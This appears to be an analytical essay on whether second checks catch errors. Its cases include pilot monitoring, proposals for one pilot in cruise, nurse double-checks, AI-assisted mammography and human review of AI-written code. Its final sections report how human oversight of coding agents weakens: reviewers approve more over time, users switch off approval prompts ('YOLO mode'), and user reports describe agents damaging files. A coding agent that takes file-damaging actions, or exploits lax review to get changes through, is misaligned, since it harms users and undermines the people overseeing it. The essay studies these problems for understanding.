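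The total is also low because Berman recorded even trivial departures from standard wording, which pilots have little reason to correct. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier programme of cockpit observations in which crews caught 36 percent of errors, and a simulator study in which they caught 63 percent. But Berman's pilots knew he was watching, so they may have been more careful than usual.

Rank seemed to affect how much monitoring pilots caught. Captains caught 27.9 percent of the other pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1 percent. Captains usually have more experience and may notice more. First officers may also notice deviations but keep quiet, because repeatedly pointing out small slips makes the cockpit tense. These two explanations call for different remedies, and counts of corrected deviations don't show how much each contributes. Dismukes and Berman thought airlines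 should do more to encourage first officers to speak up.

In a sample of 31 of the flights, 89 percent of deviations had no visible consequence, but 9 percent put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong speed or too little height above terrain. Crews on their first day together made substantially more deviations. None of these figures compares the start of a watch with the end, so they are evidence of unreliable checking but not of a vigilance decrement. They are consistent with the missed callouts in Casner and Schooler's simulator experiment.

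### One pilot in cruise while the other sleeps

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines make some long flights without the extra pilots they now carry. Regulators call this an extended minimum-crew operation. It differs from a single-pilot operation, in which one person flies from take-off to landing.

European rules currently require two pilots on commercial flights in turbojet aeroplanes or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to assess whether the proposal would be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises the manufacturers' case and the results.

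The manufacturers argue that modern aircraft already fly themselves through the cruise. They would add systems to reduce the lone pilot's workload, detect incapacitation and keep the aircraft stable until the other pilot returned. The crew would begin a solo period only if the autopilot was working and they expected no difficult weather. The lone pilot would wake the other if anything complicated happened. Both pilots would also have more chances to sleep. Each solo period would last two hours or more, much longer than the controlled rests that some airlines already allow.

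Pilots' unions reply that the second pilot does much that is hard to automate. ALPA argues that pilots sitting side by side coordinate through gestures as well as speech, and that the pilot monitoring watches for signs that the other's mental abilities are declining and can take over quickly. Its white paper *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) presents two pilots in the cockpit as the key to maintaining safety and security.

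ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* cites a study by the FAA and NASA in which lone pilots dropped tasks, used checklists less and made more errors. That result is a serious warning about a pilot handling bad weather or an emergency alone, but it is weaker evidence against solo periods limited to a quiet cruise, with a colleague asleep nearby. The union also accuses supporters of wanting to save money. Both sides have money at stake, since pilots want jobs and manufacturers want sales, so independent tests are particularly valuable.

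The European researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. The solo periods lasted 150 minutes, half an hour longer than Mackworth's watch. Workload in the first experiment was comfortable or lower, and the lone pilots reported being bored throughout. In 80 percent of the crews, participants reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

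These results suggest that a lone pilot's main difficulty in cruise is staying alert, which a workload test would not detect. But the experiment involved few people. Pilots also get tired in cruise when two are at the controls, so the 80 percent figure doesn't show how much of the fatigue came from being alone. The researchers found no good evidence elsewhere on the effects of being alone in a cockpit for a long time.

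One of the three main problems Rutten and colleagues identified is noticing that the lone pilot is ill or asleep. In a simulation from 1971, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect a subtle incapacitation, and the researchers found no equipment that could match a person. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. A vigilance device like those on trains would detect a collapse but not inattention.

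Another problem is sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking and can last up to 35 minutes. A pilot who wakes in an emergency may overestimate how well he can think, and participants found it unrealistic to sit out a fixed recovery time while a colleague struggled. Crews in the simulator handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test the hardest case, in which the emergency itself wakes the pilot. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask.

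The remaining problem is the loss of cross-checks. During one simulated emergency, a lone pilot chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. A slow fuel leak, like the one in the earlier example, could also go unnoticed if the only person comparing the fuel quantity with the flight plan made a mistake. Software could make some predictable checks, such as whether a setting matches a clearance, but the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for the full range of checks a second pilot makes.

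They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that the proposal had been shown to be unsafe. They could not assess whether the new systems would work because the manufacturers had not given them the details. But the manufacturers are asking to remove an existing safeguard, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence.

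The savings are also less certain than the dispute suggests. Rutten and colleagues expected none under Europe's current limits on duty hours, because two pilots still could not work the longer duties that now require three or four. The proposal would save money only if regulators also accepted sleep during solo periods as grounds for a longer duty.

*EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (AIN, June 2025) reported that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead with single-pilot operations. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, took this to mean that the idea had stalled for now. In the United States, the airline rule still required two pilots in February 2026.

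### The end of single-pilot exemptions for some Cessna Citations

The FAA has become stricter about small jets. Some of Cessna's Citation models are certified for one pilot and others for two. For years, the FAA granted exemptions that let a pilot with special training fly certain two-pilot models alone. On 28 September 2026, it published a policy to end them. The policy covers older models such as the Citation II and Citation V, and existing exemptions will end through separate decisions, according to the National Law Review (2026).

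The FAA had begun a review in 2024, after learning that some organisations were offering training under another organisation's exemption. It found incomplete records, training in simple simulators that the exemptions did not permit, and improper tests of pilots' skills, some with falsified records. It reviewed 14 exemption holders and withdrew or refused to renew the exemptions of 13.

It also examined 18 years of accidents. Ryan (2026) reports in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* that two-pilot models flown by one person had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as Citations certified for one pilot and flown by one person. This figure compares two kinds of aircraft, each flown by a single pilot, and the pilots' training also differed, so it doesn't show that a second pilot halves the risk.

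The figure also doesn't account for how many hours the aircraft flew. Suppose 100 of the exempted jets had four accidents while 100 of the others had two. If the exempted jets flew twice as many hours, both groups had the same accident rate per hour. If they flew half as many, their rate per hour was four times as high.

The FAA's notice refers to two fatal crashes. In May 2025, a Citation crashed near San Diego, killing all six people on board. The FAA said the plane's pilot had received an improper skills test six months earlier. In December 2025, a Citation II crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing seven people. The pilot's son, also a pilot, was on board but was not qualified to act as second in command. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of either crash.

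The FAA has a good case for ending exemptions whose conditions most holders broke or ignored, though the National Business Aviation Association, which represents companies that use business aircraft, objected that the agency had not notified the operators directly before acting. The FAA's accident figure is harder to judge from outside, and Citation Jet Pilots, an owners' and pilots' group, has filed freedom-of-information requests for the data. To learn what the second pilot contributes, analysts would need flight hours and accident counts for the same models flown with one pilot and with two.

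## When does a second check catch what the first missed?

A second pilot is most useful when she notices faults that her colleague misses. Even two careful people can overlook the same fault, and then the second check takes time without making anyone safer. Nuclear plants, hospitals and breast-screening programmes have the same problem but organise their second checks differently.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

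Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 20 percent of the faults the first missed, so 4 percent of all faults get past both.

The benefit shrinks if the checkers tend to miss the same faults. Statisticians measure this tendency with φ ("phi"), the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if one checker's misses are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same faults. If each checker misses a share p, the share that both miss is

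p² + φp(1 − p)

Here p² is the share of faults both checkers would miss if their misses were independent, and φp(1 − p) is the extra share they both miss because their misses are correlated. With p at 0.2 and φ at 0.5, both miss 12 percent of faults, three times the 4 percent they would miss if their misses were independent. The second checker still catches 80 percent of all faults, but only 40 percent of those the first one missed.

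Checkers may also take less care because they know that someone else is checking:

| Checkers | Each misses | φ | Faults that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 20% | | 20% |
| Two careful checkers | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Two careful checkers | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Two relaxed checkers | 30% | 0 | 9% |
| Two relaxed checkers | 30% | 0.5 | 20% |

If both relax and their misses also coincide, two people do no better than one careful person working alone.

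Two checkers can miss the same faults even if they never meet, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. Suppose four faults in five are easy to see, and each checker misses 5 percent of them. The rest are hard, and each checker misses 80 percent of those. Each checker misses 20 percent of all faults, and both miss the same 13 percent, because most of the faults that get past one checker are hard for the other too. Putting the checkers in separate rooms would not change this, but giving one of them a different method might, if it made the hard faults easier to see.

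### One person or two with an automated aid

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes experiments in which students worked on a simplified flight simulation. In one, 80 students worked alone. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but said that the gauges and map were always right.

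The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (commission errors). Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without it (89 compared with 84).

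The experiment on crew size used the same tasks and a similar aid. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display, but also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, across one- and two-person crews, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If a student working alone misses 1.85 events out of six, or 31 percent, two people whose misses are independent should both miss about 10 percent, or 0.6 of an event. The experiment had enough crews to detect an improvement that large, but too few to reliably detect an improvement of half an event. Perhaps the co-pilots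 hardly looked at the display, overlooked the same events as the pilots, or noticed problems without mentioning them. The error counts don't show which explanation is right.

Skitka also varied the training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and they followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Others learned that they must check, and they followed 3.31, not significantly fewer. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages had no effect.

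None of the training reduced omission errors, according to both the full report on this experiment and the article that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published about it in 2000. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction comes with a message, which reminds a trained person to check. When the aid fails to announce an event, there is no such reminder, so the person has to keep scanning the gauges unprompted. The benefit for commission errors was limited, since the best-trained students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions.

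These students had five minutes of practice and none of the callouts and checklists that airline crews use. In a parallel experiment, NASA found automation bias in pilots too, but they all worked in pairs, so the experiment could not show what the second pilot added.

### Effort and responsibility

Skitka had reasons to expect either result from the experiment. People often do simple, familiar tasks better when others are present. But they tend to put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. She cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

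An effect of that size would cancel most of the benefit of a second checker. If having a partner raised each person's misses from 20 to 40 percent, a pair with independent misses would miss 16 percent of faults. If their misses were correlated, with φ at 0.5, the pair would miss 28 percent, more than the 20 percent missed by one person working alone.

People can also leave responsibility to a machine. In the experiment with solo students, those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). But the students reported this feeling afterwards, so some may have been explaining errors they knew they had made.

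Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied accountability among professional pilots, who flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. But the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. The researchers found the link with felt accountability only in a later analysis, and it may exist only because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

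An airline therefore can't assume that telling pilots they are accountable will make them check. It also can't rely on their memory of having checked, since some pilots in this experiment remembered cues that they expected but that never appeared. A figure that each pilot has to calculate herself, as in the earlier fuel check, would be better evidence that she checked.

### Northwest Flight 188

On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet with 144 passengers on board. The pilots had been out of radio contact for 1 hour and 17 minutes. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traces the incident to a mistake in changing radio frequency. A controller in Denver told the crew to switch to a new frequency, and the first officer read it back correctly. He probably began to dial it in but never pressed the button to activate it.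 The captain was probably on a toilet break at the time, so no second pilot was there to notice.

The captain's return should have restored the second check, but the two pilots began to discuss a confusing new system for requesting their schedules. Both opened their laptops, which the airline prohibited in the cockpit, and the first officer taught the captain to use the system. They missed text messages from the airline and at least nine messages from the flight computer. They heard other radio traffic but didn't notice that nobody was calling them. The captain later estimated that the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes.

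A distraction shared by both pilots can remove the whole benefit of a second monitor. Suppose each pilot is distracted for 10 percent of a flight. If their distractions are independent, nobody is monitoring for 1 percent of the flight. If they are distracted only by talking to each other, nobody is monitoring for 10 percent, and φ is 1. An airline can prevent this by requiring one pilot to keep monitoring while the other deals with anything else.

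Air traffic controllers should also have noticed the lost contact, but they didn't identify the problem until almost 30 minutes after the flight's last transmission, and were then slow to tell their managers. The flight had passed through two sectors without checking in, and in both, a controller went off shift without telling the next one. The controllers had no standard way to record whether an aircraft had made contact. Brief losses of contact happened as often as several times a shift, which the NTSB thought had probably made the controllers complacent.

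The pilots realised where they were only when a flight attendant called to ask about their arrival. The cabin crew were not responsible for monitoring the flight, but they had taken no part in the pilots' conversation. They also had their own reason to wonder about the time, because passengers had connecting flights.

### Checking together and checking separately

Nuclear plants use two kinds of second check, called concurrent and independent verification. In concurrent verification, two workers go together to the equipment, such as a valve. They agree that it is the right one before either touches it, and one watches while the other turns it. This suits an action that could shut down the reactor, because a check afterwards could not prevent the shutdown.

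In independent verification, one worker sets a valve and leaves. Later a colleague, working alone, uses the written procedure to find the valve and check its position. This method suits backup cooling systems, where a wrongly set valve does no harm until the plant needs the system.

Working together makes it easier for both people to make the same mistake. If an experienced worker walks confidently to the wrong valve, a junior colleague may follow and check every detail of the wrong equipment. Independent verification avoids this, but both workers can still go wrong if the procedure names the wrong valve.

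Hospitals also make this distinction, at least in their written policies. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a child. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking her to confirm that the syringe should contain 2 millilitres.

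Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, report how 298 nurses in a children's hospital gave 5,140 doses. Observers recorded each check, and a reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked then looked for errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Check carried out | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
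| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses almost always followed the policy, but their checks were hardly ever independent. For these doses, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check than without one, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The study therefore found no clear benefit from primed checks, and it included too few independent checks to test whether those helped. At an average of 6.4 minutes each, the 3,332 completed checks would have taken about 355 hours.

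Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they double-checked 416. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for these doses, a statistically significant difference. A nurse who asks for help because something looks wrong may get a more serious check than one who only needs a signature. But nurses who ask may also be more careful to begin with, and because the checks weren't randomly assigned, the study can't separate these explanations.

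A systematic review described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors, and most of the studies it compared had not established whether the checks were independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids to a patient, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip these checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers. Wards that have too few nurses for joint checks probably have too few for independent checks as well.

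Even a fully independent second calculation can miss an error if both nurses start from the same wrong information. Suppose a child weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kg, but someone has recorded the weight as 44 kg. At 5 mg per kilogram, the right dose is 100 mg. Two nurses who calculate the dose from the record will both get 220 mg, and their agreement will make it look safe. Weighing the child again would reveal the mistake.

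### Two radiologists, or one and an AI system

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that many programmes, including Germany's, require two independent readings and may also need a consensus meeting or an arbitrator. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

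A second reader adds false alarms as well as cancers found, which is why a meeting or an arbitrator is useful. If two readers each independently flagged 5 percent of healthy women, and either could call a woman back for tests, together they would call back nearly 10 percent. Reviewing the cases they disagree on can reduce that number, but it can also dismiss a cancer that only one reader saw.

Even when two radiologists read each mammogram, they miss some cancers. Screening programmes track interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next scheduled screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30 percent of these on the earlier mammogram. Both radiologists look at the same images, so a tumour that is faint or hidden by dense tissue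 is hard for both to see.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of the reading. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

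Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the main results after following the women for two years. ecancer gives the numbers of cancers:

| | With AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
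| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Both ecancer and Lund University present the result as a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers, but the plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20 percent and narrowly succeeded. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that it was better.

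The larger share of cancers found at screening is a significant improvement, but hard to interpret. With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so without AI support, most of the extra ones would probably have stayed undiagnosed for those two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds would help settle this.

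MASAI changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the benefit came from the risk scores or from the marks on the images. Because the radiologists saw the software's marks, the two checks were not independent. A radiologist who trusted the marks too much could miss an unmarked tumour, just as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not announce. The results suggest that any such effect was smaller than the benefit of the software, at least for these moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The trial used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

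*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the software's results. A mammogram went to the consensus meeting if the software's risk score was high enough, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists and the software together did better than two radiologists alone.

In the same trial, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and the software found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with a plausible range from no difference to 9 percent more. The software alone found 2 percent fewer than two radiologists, which could be due to chance. Adding a radiologist to the software raised detection by only about 6 percent, which suggests that the radiologist and the software mostly found the same cancers. A different method helps only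 as far as it finds different faults, and a person and a machine looking at the same image may miss many of the same cancers. The same concern applies when an AI system reviews code.

### Measuring and reducing shared misses

An employer can measure φ by giving two checkers the same planted faults and recording their answers separately. Suppose it plants 100 faults and each checker misses 20. φ is 0 if both checkers missed 4 of the same faults, and 0.5 if they missed 12 of the same faults.

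Without planted faults, agreement between checkers can be misleading. Suppose a job contains 100 faults that nobody has counted. Each checker finds 80, and 72 of these are the same, so together they find 88. A standard way to estimate the total is to assume that the second checker found the same share of all the faults as of the first checker's. She found 72 of those 80, or 90 percent, so her own 80 faults imply a total of about 89, with only one left to find. In fact 12 remain, because the method treats the checkers' misses as independent when they are correlated (φ = 0.5).

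To reduce shared misses, an employer has to change how the second person checks. In the earlier example of a slow fuel leak, a second pilot who looks at the same display and agrees with her colleague's reading adds very little. She could instead add the fuel burned, as measured by the engines' flow meters, to the fuel remaining. If the total is well below the amount on board at departure, fuel may be leaking. This method uses separate information, so it can reveal a leak even if the flight plan contains a mistake.

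She should also write down her total before she hears what her colleague thinks, because a reassuring answer might lead her to explain away a small discrepancy. The airline should make her, rather than the crew in general, responsible for deciding whether the figures agree. The hospital and pilot studies support these two measures only indirectly.

Independent checks also take time and staff, so an employer may have to use them selectively. The children's hospital might prevent more harm by replacing its primed checks with independent checks of the medicines that are most dangerous at the wrong dose, but it would need a trial to find out.

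## Does human review of AI-generated code become less careful over time?

Software teams also rely on a second check, in which someone other than the author usually reads a change and decides whether to accept it before it enters the shared code base. When an AI system has written the change, the reviewer may be the only person who reads it closely. Reviewers approve more AI-written code as they gain experience of reviewing it, but researchers have not yet shown that experienced reviewers miss more faults.

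### From task to merged code

A programmer gives a coding agent a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent edits the files, usually runs the project's tests, and submits the result as a pull request. A human reviewer sees the lines the agent added and removed, the test results, and often comments from a separate AI reviewer. She can attach inline comments to particular lines. She then approves the pull request, requests changes, or leaves her comments without a verdict. After approval, someone merges the change into the code base. If it later causes trouble, the team can revert (remove) it.

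The reviewer of AI-generated code is often the programmer who set the task. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied public projects on GitHub. The programmer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests; the comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. This programmer didn't write the code but chose the task and wants it finished, so the review isn't an independent check.

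Reviewers have far more AI-generated code to read than they did two years ago. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

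*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how AI-generated code affects reviewers. It covers 802 developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. By the end of the study, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

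| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without writing anything. Reviewers therefore seem to have put about as much effort into commenting as before, but spread it over much more code.

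Merge and revert rates stayed almost flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the merge rate can't show whether reviewers have become too lenient, because leniency keeps it high. Reverts count only faults that somebody notices and fixes by removing the whole change. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers had to submit more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. They acknowledge that all these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

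### How code review differs from a watch

Code stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it, unlike the pointer on Mackworth's clock, which moved every second whether or not the observer was looking. A reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds can reread the lines, so the lapse may slow her down rather than make her miss a fault. Carelessness is more likely to show up as stopping too early, or as deciding that a file doesn't need reading at all.

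The reviewer also has to judge meaning. A line of code can make sense on its own and still be wrong because of something in another file. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research showing that programmers have trouble finding faults of this kind. Reviewers with a larger working memory found more of them, and large, complex changes made reviewers perform worse. These difficulties exist from the start of a review. Laboratory research on watching for meaningful symbols has produced results too mixed to help much in predicting whether the difficulties grow as the review goes on.

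Faults and doubtful choices are also much more common in code than double jumps were on the clock (about one movement in a hundred). *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code initially requested changes in 11 percent of their reviews and approved in only 28 percent. A reviewer who keeps finding problems has good reason to keep looking. But faults may become rarer as agents improve, and rare faults are easier to miss.

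### Approving an agent's actions

Many coding agents also ask the user to allow or refuse individual actions as they work, such as running a command or deleting a file. Answering these requests is much closer to Mackworth's task, because the agent sets the pace, nearly every request is harmless, and the user has to spot the rare exception.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files. The user's own review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking (sometimes called "YOLO mode") because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Unlike observers at Mackworth's clock, many users of coding agents can switch the task off. The reports come only from people who had something to report, so they don't show how common the practice is.

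Some users would miss a dangerous action even on the first approval prompt of the day. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script might do anything, and even an attentive user can't tell what from the prompt.

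In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The industry calls this approval fatigue, but habituation may be a more accurate term, since rest would not make a familiar prompt seem new. Some participants also skipped checks because they were short of time.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes usage data from Anthropic in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching the work as a whole, which could be a better use of their attention. The data don't show whether they caught more harmful actions or fewer.

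### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether reviewers change over time. They used a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin, submitted to open-source projects between January and July 2025. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and put each person's reviews in chronological order, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

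Reviewers approved in 30.1 percent of their reviews in the earlier half and 36.8 percent in the later half. About half of them (52 percent) became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest did not change. The differences are larger between the first tenth and the last tenth of reviews:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
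| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Busy reviewers strongly influence the figures for tenths, because 173 of the 400 reviewers wrote roughly three-quarters of the reviews. The comparison of halves doesn't depend on them, since the approval rate still rises from 30.5 to 36.6 percent when every reviewer counts equally.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Most of that time is probably waiting, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

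Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects to find out whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved human-written code more often than agents' code (37.8 percent compared with 30.7). By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1 percent, about 10 points below the rate for agents' code. The gap was wider in July, but that figure is based on only 207 reviews of human-written code. The comparison also covers reviewers as a group; only 26 people had reviewed enough in both periods for Yu and colleagues to follow them individually.

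### Habituation, better code or a longer queue?

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They suggest that after seeing a long series of harmless pull requests, reviewers began to approve them without looking closely. They note that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also reduced their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). In their view, reviewers who had only learned that the agents deserved more trust would have approved more often but inspected the code just as thoroughly.

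The number of comments doesn't show how carefully a reviewer read the code, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. A rise in approvals will therefore reduce the average number of comments, whatever caused the rise. If approvals never had inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the rise in approvals from 27.9 to 42.4 percent would by itself reduce the average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, which is nearly the whole fall that Yu and colleagues observed.

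Approval rates are just as ambiguous. Imagine a reviewer who approves every pull request in which she sees no fault:

| Per 100 pull requests | With a fault | Faults she catches | She approves | Approved with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Later, if the code is better | 72 | 63 | 37 | 9 |
| Later, if she is less careful | 80 | 63 | 37 | 17 |

Her approval rate rises from 30 to 37 percent in both cases, about as much as in the study. She misses slightly fewer faults in one case and 70 percent more in the other. Only a count of the faults in the code could distinguish the two cases, and Yu and colleagues did not have one. They acknowledge this and add that if the agents had improved, the rise in approvals was rational.

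They offer several reasons to doubt that better code is the explanation. The agents' pull requests stayed the same size, so reviewers were not being given smaller changes to approve. This is useful evidence, but the length of a change doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty.

They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date had almost no effect. If updates to the agents had improved the code for everybody, the date should have mattered. But experience and date rise together for every reviewer, and the median reviewer's 17 reviews are very little data for separating their effects. Reviewers may also learn which tasks an agent does well and how to describe them. In that case the code would improve with experience, and approving more of it would be reasonable.

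Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. Such similar rises would be odd if only one agent had improved, but all the agents in the analysis received updates during 2025. Across the whole sample, the rise was clearly above zero only for Copilot.

Anthropic provides separate evidence that agents' code can improve this quickly, though it was assessing its own product over a later period. It reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. Another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

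A longer queue could also lead to more approvals, because a reviewer with thirty pull requests waiting has less time for each. The growing delays fit this explanation. An older study of the Chromium OS project, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), fits it too. It compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviews that took longer were more likely to catch the defect, and developers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch it. The second result is surprising if experience helps, and the study recommends distributing reviews more evenly to avoid fatigue. But a developer's total number of reviews reflects years of work as well as current workload, and busy reviewers may get the hardest changes.

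Yu's data give weaker support to the queue explanation. Reviewers' delays had almost no relationship with their approvals (the average correlation was 0.08, which could easily be chance). Overload should also have made reviewers more lenient about human-written code, but approvals of that code fell. Habituation to agents could explain why the approval rates for agents' code and human code diverged, but so could a change in how teams assigned tasks. If teams gave the easy tasks to agents and kept the difficult ones for people, approvals would rise for agents' code and fall for human code even if the reviewers didn't change.

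Workload seems to have mattered more at the company that He and colleagues studied. Reviewers' silent approvals increased as their queues grew, but they did not treat AI-written code more lightly than other code. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests from the same month. After the target came in, the AI-written ones also drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merge. These findings are hard to reconcile with reviewers having stopped looking at AI-written code in particular, and fit better with reviewers having too much code of every kind to review.

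None of this rules out habituation in the 400 reviewers, and the rise in approvals may have had several causes. But there is only weak evidence that approvals rose because reviewers read less carefully.

### Did the comments get worse?

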